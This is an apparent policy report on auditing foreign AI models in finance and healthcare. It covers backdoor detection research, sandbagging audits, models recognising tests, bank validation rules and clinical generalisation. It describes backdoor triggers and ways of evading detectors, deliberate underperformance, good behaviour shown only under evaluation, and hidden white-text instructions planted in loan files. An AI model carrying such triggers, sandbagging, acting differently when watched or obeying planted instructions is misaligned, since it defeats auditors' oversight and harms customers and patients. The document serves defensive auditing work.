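The proof covers any model when auditors have only black-box access. The attacker adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature and changes the output when it finds one. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the change, so the proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Online banking relies on the same assumption. However, an auditor who can inspect the model's internals might notice the added component.

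The proof for white-box access is more surprising but covers far fewer models. It applies to certain simple classifiers that compute many random features of the input and train only a final layer to weigh them. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. Even someone with the weights and training data can't distinguish the tampered model from an untampered one, provided that a problem cryptographers believe to be hard really is hard.

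Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. This means that no detector can catch every backdoor, but those that researchers plant by ordinary training often leave traces. The white-box proof doesn't cover today's language models, whose developers train all the layers, so it is still unknown whether someone could hide a backdoor in one of these from an auditor with full access.

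*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on attackers who can only poison training data. If a model can learn the rule for recognising a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it too by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, poisoning can't install it. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

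Kaneko's result gives an auditor limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and an auditor normally has none. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, a method other researchers have used to put cryptographic triggers into language models. It is therefore much more reassuring about a stranger who plants text on the internet than about a developer who acts for a government.

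It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In 2025 Goldwasser and three other researchers showed how to do this when the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. Suppose a correct credit score is just a weighted sum of an applicant's figures, and the bank's model computes it accurately for nearly all inputs. The bank can add random numbers $r$ to the applicant's figures $x$, ask the model to score both $x+r$ and $r$, and subtract:

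$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

The model receives the applicant's figures only after random numbers have been added to them, so a trigger hidden in the real figures has no effect. Repeating the query with different random numbers corrects for occasional wrong answers. There is no known equivalent for a patient summary, because random words added to a medical record can't be subtracted from the summary afterwards.

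### Results of the TrojAI programme

In 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched TrojAI, the largest public effort to detect backdoors. Teams built detectors, and NIST and other evaluators ran them on collections of clean and backdoored models. The first collections contained image classifiers, and later ones included language models. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

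One group of detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. These were fast and did best on small models when the team had a reference set of similar models to learn from. On large networks, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to separate from ordinary variation. DeepSeek-R1 would be hard to audit this way because it is huge and nobody has a collection of clean and backdoored copies to learn from.

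Trigger reconstruction was arguably the programme's most successful approach. For each category in an image classifier, a program searches for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign every image to that category. If a small patch of pixels makes it label every image "speed limit", while every other category needs a much larger change, the patch is probably a trigger. A language model has no short list of categories to work through, and its vocabulary is too large for a simple search. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection methods obsolete.

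Detectors also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as treating grass as a sign that a picture contains a cow, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut like a backdoor. An operator would want to know about both kinds of trigger, but a regulator who found one in a Chinese model would still have to show that someone had planted it. The programme also did not find a way to remove backdoors completely, and a repaired model could still contain remnants. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that the defender plant a backdoor, then remove unknown ones through the internal mechanisms they share with it.

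Later attempts on language models show how difficult trigger reconstruction can be. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the auditor already knew the bad behaviour and that the trigger was an idea, such as a certain year, rather than an arbitrary string. Their methods found the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and gave contestants the complete files. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the entrant zxsimon, lists automatically trying random prompts among the ideas that didn't quite work.

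### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, avoids most of the search by getting the model to output its training examples. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well, so some of the resulting text often contains the trigger.
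2. It looks for strings that recur in this text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and scores its effect. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer. The rest of the prompt also draws little on the trigger in the model's internal calculations.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically.

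The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner missed the other five fixed-phrase models because it either didn't pick the trigger out of the leaked text or didn't rank it among the ten best candidates.

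Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two competing scanners on some of the fixed-phrase models. The table shows how many of the backdoored models each one detected.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
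| Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion) | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT is designed to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan works only if the target behaviour is known in advance. Both did worse in this comparison than their developers had claimed, though the team that ran it was testing its own scanner against rivals. BAIT's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or twelve, so they may include results from other models.

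Microsoft's team tested the scanner on a narrow range of backdoors. It planted nearly all of them itself, by fine-tuning models to respond to fixed triggers, and the largest model had 14 billion weights. The scanner's last step also needs a way to measure bad behaviour. The team had one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, and neither would be likely to detect a model that was lenient towards certain loan applicants. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) advises using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

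The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training examples. Another group found only weak evidence of such memorisation in its own backdoored model. A scan that finds nothing could therefore mean that the model is clean, or that it has a backdoor but didn't memorise the poisoned examples.

### Probes on activations

A probe checks a model's activations for signs of a backdoor while the model processes an input. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built one for their sleeper agents without examples of the trigger. They took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired it with the answers "yes" and "no", and recorded the activations for each. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations for a new input lie along it. The probe separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones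 with an AUROC above 99%, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The probe can react only when the trigger is present, so it is of little use in an audit before deployment. It is better suited to monitoring the model once it is in use. A bank that runs Qwen on its own machines could apply a probe to every request.

Even an accurate probe would produce many false alarms, because triggers are rare. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests and the bank handles 100,000 a day, staff would have to review about 1,000 false alarms every day. The bank could set a stricter threshold, but the probe would then miss more real triggers.

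*LLM Forensics* (2026) used a finer method that splits the activations into thousands of features. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control what the model did, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance.

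### Comparison with a related model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a related one that the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect, records its activations and fine-tunes the related model until its own activations match. The related model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour this way, but not what the suspect does near a trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures the gap for each prompt $x$:

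$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\left(1-\cos\big(h^{\text{related}}_{\ell}(x),\,h^{\text{suspect}}_{\ell}(x)\big)\right)$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$. Prompts with a large gap deserve a closer look.

The gap is also large for prompts that only resemble the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to misbehave when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary ones, so an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger would have had a strong hint. The method gave a clear signal on all eight backdoored models tested.

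Those models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers had deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers. The method can't lead an auditor to a trigger that is a random string, because such a string resembles nothing else. It also only ranks the groups of prompts, so someone has to examine those that stand out. At the threshold used in the study, about 26 of the 518 groups would stand out in any model by chance. The signal for political censorship was weaker. Prompts on sensitive Chinese topics stood out in a Qwen model but hardly at all in a DeepSeek one, and Haselhorst and colleagues stress that such a difference can't show intent.

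An attacker could try to evade the method by keeping the suspect's activations close to the related model's. When the researchers tried this as hard as they could on the Harry Potter model, the revealing group of prompts fell to 86th place out of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They tested this on only one backdoor, so a more skilled attacker might do better.

When an auditor compares a foreign model with a related one, the choice of related model affects what the comparison can reveal. Comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 could reveal something Anysphere had added, but not something Moonshot had built into both. To check Moonshot's own work, an auditor needs a clean model from another developer, but models from different developers also differ in many harmless ways.

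### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Most developers want high scores, but a developer that feared an export ban might want its model to look harmless in a government's cyber tests. In UK AISI's auditing game, investigators misclassified most of the models even after fine-tuning them.

According to Taylor and colleagues, ordinary methods failed partly because the team that built the models had trained the underperforming ones to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. The resulting mistakes looked like those of a model performing at its full ability, so reading the transcripts didn't help. The team also gave the normal models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious and caused false positives in the probes. In an earlier trial with simpler models, reading transcripts and varying the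 prompts had mostly worked.

Fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability only when the examples came from the task the model was underperforming on. A hospital that wants to know how well a model can summarise records should therefore fine-tune it on a few correct summaries from its own wards. A government testing for dangerous abilities has a harder job, because it needs examples of the dangerous task done correctly.

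Both underperforming models came from the same Llama model, and each had a password that restored its full ability. A model that had developed its own reason to underperform might resist fine-tuning more strongly, or might reveal in its written reasoning that it was underperforming. CAISI's scores for Chinese models are in this sense lower bounds, because they measure what the models did in the tests and a model could be capable of more.

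### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise an evaluation and behave differently in one. Fangcun reported signs of this in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This need not involve deceit, because published tests have a recognisable style, with invented companies and tidy questions, and a model may have seen thousands of them in training. Whatever the cause, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence that the model will behave well in real use.

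Test detection can greatly raise the bound calculated earlier. Suppose the model detects 90% of the bank's ten thousand tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 1,000 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If the model detects every test, the clean result provides no evidence about its behaviour in service. The bank can't simply correct for this because it doesn't know what share of the tests the model detects.

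A bank can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by using real requests from its own records, in the same format and with the same tools as in daily use. It can also have people, or another model, try to tell the tests from real requests. If they can, the tested model probably can too. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it has flagged a request as a possible test, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

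The bank should also keep checking a sample of the model's work after deployment, when there is no test for it to recognise. Banerjee and Aarne go further and recommend treating every model as possibly compromised, by limiting what it can do and isolating it from other systems. A backdoor could do much less harm in a model that can only draft summaries for a clerk than in one that can move money.

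### Public evidence of a state-planted backdoor

No public evidence shows that a government has planted a backdoor in a released AI model. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models had "never been established with any solid evidence". In the nearest documented case, one security researcher poisoned the training data of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

The report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee gives a recent example of harm involving a Chinese model. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker was using the model's ordinary abilities, so the attack is a reason to improve a bank's defences but doesn't suggest that a bank's own copy of DeepSeek contains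 a backdoor. The committees may have stronger evidence in their classified annex.

The lack of a public case is only weak reassurance, because the available detectors could easily miss a carefully hidden backdoor in a large model. But a government might hesitate to plant one, because anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and examine it years later with better tools, and a confirmed backdoor would badly damage the developer's business abroad. If a bank sends its data to DeepSeek's own service, the Chinese government could order the company to hand the data over, which would be simpler than using a backdoor.

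## What an audit requires in finance

Banks have an established procedure, called model validation, for deciding whether a model is fit for a stated use. They developed it because they relied on models they couldn't fully check long before anyone worried about backdoors, and even a model nobody has tampered with can cost a bank a lot of money if it underestimates how many borrowers will default.

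### How a bank validates a model

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) sets out the current American approach to validation. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, from 2011.

Validators usually begin by assessing conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design makes sense. They review its assumptions, the choice of data and the developer's own tests. With a credit scoring model, for example, they might check whether the training data included loans from a recession.

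Next comes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a score predicts that 2% of 5,000 borrowers will default within a year. That is 100 defaults, and if borrowers default independently of each other, the actual number should usually fall within

$$np \pm 1.96\sqrt{np(1-p)} = 100 \pm 19$$

where $n$ is the number of loans and $p$ the predicted default rate. If 130 borrowers default, the score has probably underestimated the risk. In practice this range is too narrow, because a recession hits many borrowers at once, so a validator would want several years of results before blaming the model.

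Validators can also benchmark the model by running a different one on the same cases and investigating where their results differ. After approval, the bank monitors the model because customers and markets change. Throughout, regulators look for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing in the bank to get them fixed.

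When a vendor doesn't disclose how its model works, the review of conceptual soundness is weakened most. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still understand the model's design and development data, though the regulators acknowledge that the bank may not receive the code, data or methodology. Validators can partly work around this by changing one input at a time and checking whether the output changes as expected. For example, if an applicant's income rises by $10,000 and nothing else changes, the score shouldn't get worse.

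The bank can still carry out the other steps fairly well. Outcomes analysis needs only the vendor's scores and the bank's own repayment records, and benchmarking and monitoring need little more. But these steps only show how well the model has worked so far. If the bank doesn't know the model's assumptions, it has less warning of the conditions in which the model would stop working.

### What SR 26-2 leaves out

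SR 26-2 isn't binding. The regulators state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor model management results in a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC finalised a definition of "unsafe or unsound", which PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes as a higher bar. An examiner who finds a badly validated model therefore has to connect it to a more serious problem before demanding changes.

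The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a machine-learning model that scores credit but not Qwen summarising a loan file. The exclusion would presumably still apply if a bank used Qwen to produce a credit score, even though that score would serve the same purpose as one from a covered model.

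General banking and consumer law still applies to the excluded systems. In June 2026, examiners were also using existing frameworks for models and vendors to assess banks' AI, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls such AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that examiners look mainly at what would happen if the system failed and how freely it can act. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may also consider where the system came from, and whether a vendor's product depends on another company's model.

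This framework isn't binding either, but banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. The framework covers only institutions that the OCC supervises, so it doesn't apply to state-chartered banks, whatever their size.

Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed people who say American regulators are also asking banks in examinations whether they use Chinese-developed technology. The regulators were still gathering information and hadn't told banks what to do about such technology.

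More guidance may follow. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, says that the three agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They don't seem to have issued that request by the end of November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC did publish a request of its own, about how it examines banks' information technology.

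The agencies have also proposed looser guidance on vendors to replace the 2023 version, which they think banks applied too broadly. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that under the new text, a bank could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or there are few alternatives. A bank might cite this to justify using a foreign model whose developer won't answer questions.

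### Audit rights in Europe and Britain

European banks have firmer rights, at least on paper. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When a technology provider supports a critical or important function, its contract must give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the provider and to copy relevant documents. The bank also needs a tested plan for leaving the provider, and the contract must require the service to continue during a transition period. Several banks can share one audit, which helps those too small to get much attention from a large provider.

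DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory agencies designate technology providers as critical and oversee them directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Financial firms can keep using a designated provider based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. If a provider refuses to supply information, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

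The subsidiary gives European officials a company they can question and fine, but it might not hold the model's weights or training records. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the other country's authorities do not object. If DeepSeek were designated, for example, Chinese authorities could still block an inspection of its premises in Hangzhou.

In Britain, the Treasury decides which providers are "critical third parties", meaning companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England and two other regulators can then demand information, commission expert reviews and give the provider directions about the services it provides to financial firms. A designated company must test its resilience, report serious incidents and assess itself every year, but it doesn't need a British subsidiary. The rules took effect in January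 2025. A year later the Treasury had designated no providers, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay.

Both regimes are mainly about whether a service keeps running. A hosted credit model could meet every resilience requirement and still systematically underestimate the risk of lending to restaurants. The bank would still have to find that error itself, though in Europe it could use its audit rights to help.

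### The Financial Stability Board and the banks' reply

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, covers third-party AI in the last of the 12 practices recommended in its consultation *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). If a bank can't get enough information from a provider, the FSB suggests "compensating controls", such as more testing before use, closer human supervision or restricting the model to less important tasks. The FSB admits that these controls are second-best. If they don't reduce the risk enough, the bank may decide not to use the model.

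The practices are voluntary. The FSB published the final version in October, with stronger recommendations on AI agents. In higher-risk uses, the FSB now wants clear triggers that require an agent to ask for human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

The industry broadly supported the draft but objected that banks often can't get the information they are supposed to assess. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reply from the Institute of International Finance, a trade association, reports that 58% of financial firms in its 2025 survey required the same level of validation for outside models as for their own. In the 2026 survey, more than half said they could not validate both equally well. Most said they had limited access to the outside model's architecture, training data and update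 details, and could not test its performance independently. Providers also add AI to existing products without telling customers, so a bank may not know it has a new model to validate.

GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, adds that many banks lack the bargaining power to demand warranties or compensation. Both groups would benefit from lighter duties, so they have a motive to stress these difficulties. But a bank's weak bargaining position doesn't make a model any safer for customers, and a bank that can't find out enough to meet its legal obligations can choose not to buy the model.

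The argument over exit plans is more finely balanced, because the right answer depends on the task. The FSB suggested that a bank might do the work by hand if it lost access to a model. The IIF calls this unrealistic for high-volume automation, because banks don't keep spare staff, and prefers plans based on switching providers. If a bank handles 20,000 loan files a year and a model saves half an hour on each, working without it would take another 10,000 hours, or about six full-time employees. A bank could manage that, but it couldn't check millions of card payments by hand.

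### Downloaded weights and the missing contract

All these audit rights depend on a contract or on a provider that supplies a service. A bank that downloads Alibaba's Qwen may have neither, because nobody has agreed to answer its questions, report incidents or give it access to records. The 2023 American guidance on third parties covers business arrangements "by contract or otherwise", so a regulator might decide that a download counts. The bank would then have duties but no rights against Alibaba. DORA has a similar gap, because its audit clauses go into contracts with service providers, and a developer that only publishes a model for download may not count as a service provider.

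The bank could instead buy the model from a domestic company that packages and supports it. That contract can include audit rights, but they would cover the vendor's records, not Alibaba's. *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (Clark Hill, 2026) describes the FDIC's plan for a body to help certify banks' vendors, but a foreign developer that gives its weights away has little reason to apply.

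In return, a bank that downloads the weights avoids much of what the IIF's members complain about. Holding the weights closes three of the four gaps in the survey, leaving only the training data. The bank may therefore know more about its model than one that has full contractual rights but whose vendor answers slowly and vaguely.

### A bank with two foreign models

A hypothetical US national bank with $50 billion in assets wants to run a foreign open-weight model on its own servers to summarise loan files for its credit officers. It is also considering a credit score for personal loans that a foreign vendor calculates on the vendor's servers. The score comes from conventional machine learning, so SR 26-2 covers it. The summariser falls under the OCC's framework.

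That framework has four illustrative tiers of risk. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the lowest as human-controlled use that exposes no customer or financial data, and the highest as significantly autonomous use that could affect customers or finances. The summariser probably belongs between the two, because it reads customers' files but a credit officer makes the decision.

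The bank's first document should define what the summariser may do. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests writing such limits so that someone can test them. For example, an auditor can check "Summarises the file, never recommends a decision and has no access to email", but "Helps with lending" is too vague.

Outcomes analysis is difficult for summaries, because no later event shows whether a summary was right. The FSB gives an example with the same lack of a "ground truth", in which staff compare the text with the source documents and repeat queries hours or days apart to see whether the answers change. This bank could ask credit officers to list the facts each summary must contain, such as missed payments, guarantees and other lenders' claims on the collateral. They should make the lists before they see the model's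 work, so that a fluent summary doesn't influence them.

Suppose the bank will accept a serious error in at most 1% of summaries. As with hijacking attempts, 300 clean results would be enough to support the conclusion that the model meets this limit, but if one contained a serious error, 300 would be too few. With 775 files, the bank could find three errors and still reach the same conclusion.

Borrowers supply many of the documents in a loan file, so hijacking is a real concern. An applicant could instruct the model to leave out a lawsuit by putting white text on a white page. The testers should plant hidden instructions like this in every type of document the bank accepts, including scans.

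The credit officers need testing as well. The OCC wants human oversight to be substantive, and people who read hundreds of good summaries may stop checking them. The bank can insert known errors into the summaries and count how many the officers catch. With 20,000 files a year and a 1% rate of serious errors, 200 summaries would contain one, and officers who caught 80% of those would still miss 40.

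A bank can check the vendor's credit score against loan outcomes, but the vendor should first explain which borrowers it trained the score on. A score built on borrowers in Germany or Singapore may not work in Ohio. The bank then applies the score to past loans, using only what it knew about each applicant at the time. These loans should be more recent than the vendor's training data, since the vendor may have adjusted the score to fit earlier years.

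The bank can't check the score on people it turned down, because it doesn't know whether they would have repaid. This matters if the bank hopes to use the new score to approve some of them. It could lend small amounts to a random sample of applicants it would normally reject, but it would probably lose money on the experiment.

American law requires a lender to give a rejected applicant specific reasons, so the vendor has to supply reasons even if it keeps the formula secret. The bank can test these reasons too. If the stated reason is "too many recent credit applications", resubmitting the case with fewer applications should improve the score. Testing for discrimination is harder, because lenders generally can't ask about race on personal loan applications. Testers often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors.

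Once the score is in use, defaults may take a year or more to appear. Banks watch for earlier signs with the population stability index, which measures how far the mix of applicants has shifted:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of applicants in score band $i$ when the bank validated the model, and $a_i$ is the share now. If the low, middle and high bands go from 20%, 60% and 20% to 35%, 50% and 15%, the index is about 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 deserves a closer look and anything above 0.25 is a major shift. The index doesn't distinguish a change in the applicants from a change the vendor made to the score.

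To check whether a scoring model has changed, the bank can resubmit the same 500 old applications every week. A conventional model, unlike a language model, should return exactly the same scores each time. If the scores differ, the model or the data behind it has changed.

Neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework sets numerical pass marks, so those in the table are only illustrations. The bank should set its own pass marks before it sees any results.

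| | Open-weight summariser | Foreign vendor's credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Missing or invented facts; repeated runs; hidden instructions; officers' ability to catch errors | Predicted against actual defaults; comparison with the current score; accuracy of reasons; discrimination |
| Data | 775 past loan files, with required facts listed in advance | Several years of loans made after the vendor's training data ends |
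| Pass marks | No more than 3 files with serious errors; no successful hijacking; officers catch at least 80% of planted errors | Ranks borrowers at least as well as the current score; defaults within the expected range; stability index below 0.1 |
| Documents | Statement of purpose; file hashes; licence; record of any fine-tuning; test results; plan for working without it | Description of the design and training data; list of inputs; contract with audit rights, notice of changes and help with leaving |
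| What stays unverifiable | What was in the training data; whether there is a well-hidden backdoor | The formula and training data, if withheld; results for applicants the bank would reject; what the vendor does with applicants' data |

Passing one audit isn't enough, because the vendor can change the score afterwards. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC makes the same point about generative systems that outside companies can modify. The bank could run the new score alongside its current one for a year before relying on it. In an FSB example, a retail lender does something similar with a machine-learning model it can't fully explain.

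### When many banks use the same model

Even a thorough audit by one bank won't reveal how many other banks depend on the same model. Suppose ten banks use ten unrelated models, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that all ten models fail in the same year is practically zero, but if all ten banks use one model, the chance that they all face a failure is 2%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with a shared model they happen together, leaving no healthy bank among the ten to take over the lending.

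A shared credit score that underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants would lead all ten banks to lend them too much, and the banks would lose money at the same time. A shared score that wrongly rejects a customer would shut that person out of all ten. With a shared summariser, a fraudster who found a hidden instruction that worked could try it at all ten banks.

Hosted models can also disappear for everybody at once, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. Open weights remove that danger because each bank has its own copy, but every copy has the same flaws. Using models from two vendors doesn't help much if both vendors built theirs on Qwen.

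In its draft, the FSB asks each bank to record which AI providers it depends on and to plan for losing the ones behind its most important uses. GFMA replies that regulators should treat concentration as a risk to the whole system instead of leaving individual banks to manage it. It has a good point, since a bank can diversify its own suppliers but can't see its competitors'. If every bank plans to switch to the same alternative provider, that provider may not have the capacity for all of them.

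European supervisors are better placed to see the overall pattern, because DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology providers and make it available to the authorities. But a free download involves no such contract, so fifty European banks could run the same Chinese open-weight model on their own servers without the developer appearing in any of their registers. Supervisors could detect this by asking each bank to name the base model behind every important system, including systems it bought under another name.

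## What an audit requires in healthcare

Hospitals validate models much as banks do, by comparing predictions with what happened. But a medical record depends on which tests the doctors ordered, which scanner took the image and how staff coded the diagnosis, as well as on how ill the patient was. These factors differ between countries, so a model that is accurate where it was built can fail elsewhere.

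### Why a model may fail abroad

Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, tested how well a model transferred between Boston and Amsterdam. The model uses intensive-care records to predict septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The table gives its AUROC, a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5.

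| Trained on records from | Tested in Boston | Tested in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Amsterdam | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The 0.83 comes from the model's original developers. Training on both sets of records helped, but in each city a model trained only on local records did best. One reason is that the two hospitals recorded different things. A common kidney measurement was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data. Amsterdam also gave patients' ages only in bands, to protect their privacy. The study covers one hospital per country, with records ending in 2012 and 2016, so it can't separate the effect of the country from that of the hospital.

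Coding habits can skew a model's predictions even when its data omits the country. *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* describes a model built on European injury records. It scored 0.80 in countries it had trained on and averaged 0.66 in countries it hadn't. The researchers had removed the country from the data, but a second program could still identify it from the remaining fields 95.3% of the time, mostly from how staff had coded objects, activities and injuries.

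Differences in patients and equipment can also make a model less accurate in a new country. Models that predict severe dengue in children had AUROCs 11% and 17% lower in Thailand than in Vietnam, where researchers had trained them, and generally underestimated the risk, according to *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children*. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, which compared breast X-rays from four countries, found that AUROC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when a model moved from one country to another. Treatment habits can have the same effect. If doctors in one country order antibiotics early and a model treats the order as a sign of infection, it will warn later in countries where doctors wait.

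Language models also have to interpret local shorthand correctly. In French records, "IVG" can mean left-sided heart failure or abortion, and a model trained mostly on English text may choose the wrong meaning.

A clinical model doesn't always perform worse in a foreign country. The American company Epic Systems sells hospitals patient-record software and models that run inside it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's model for predicting readmissions scored 0.69 in Lucerne, Switzerland, almost the same as its average of 0.70 across all the studies. The scores of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single American network. A hospital can therefore learn more about how a model will perform from whether its patients and machines resemble the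 developer's than from the developer's nationality.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a positive result

Suppose a foreign model detects 85% of patients with a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). The chance that a positive result is right also depends on the prevalence $\pi$, the share of patients who have the disease:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.85\,\pi}{0.85\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi)}$$

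Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a model's positive results that are correct. If the developer tested the model on 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic where 20% had the disease, and the model flagged 170 of the 200 who were ill and 80 of the 800 who weren't, its PPV was 68%. With the same error rates, among 1,000 patients in a general hospital where 2% have the disease, the model would flag 17 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who aren't, for a PPV of about 15%.

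The model and its AUROC haven't changed, but most of its alarms are now false. For 68% of alarms to be correct again without missing more patients, the hospital would need a specificity of about 99.2%. An auditor should therefore ask what share of patients in the vendor's study were ill. The example is slightly optimistic because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often change when patients are less severely ill.

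### Four steps of local validation

A hospital can validate a model in four steps, each riskier for patients than the last. Google's system for reading mammograms, an American model tested in the British National Health Service (NHS), illustrates the early steps. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), many of whom work for Google, describe the tests in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

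The hospital starts with a retrospective test on cases whose outcomes it already knows. Kelly and colleagues used mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services and counted any cancer found within 39 months. Without this long follow-up, a cancer that every reader missed would count as a correct all-clear. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer and correctly cleared 94.3% of the others, while the first human reader flagged 43.7% and cleared 95.2%.

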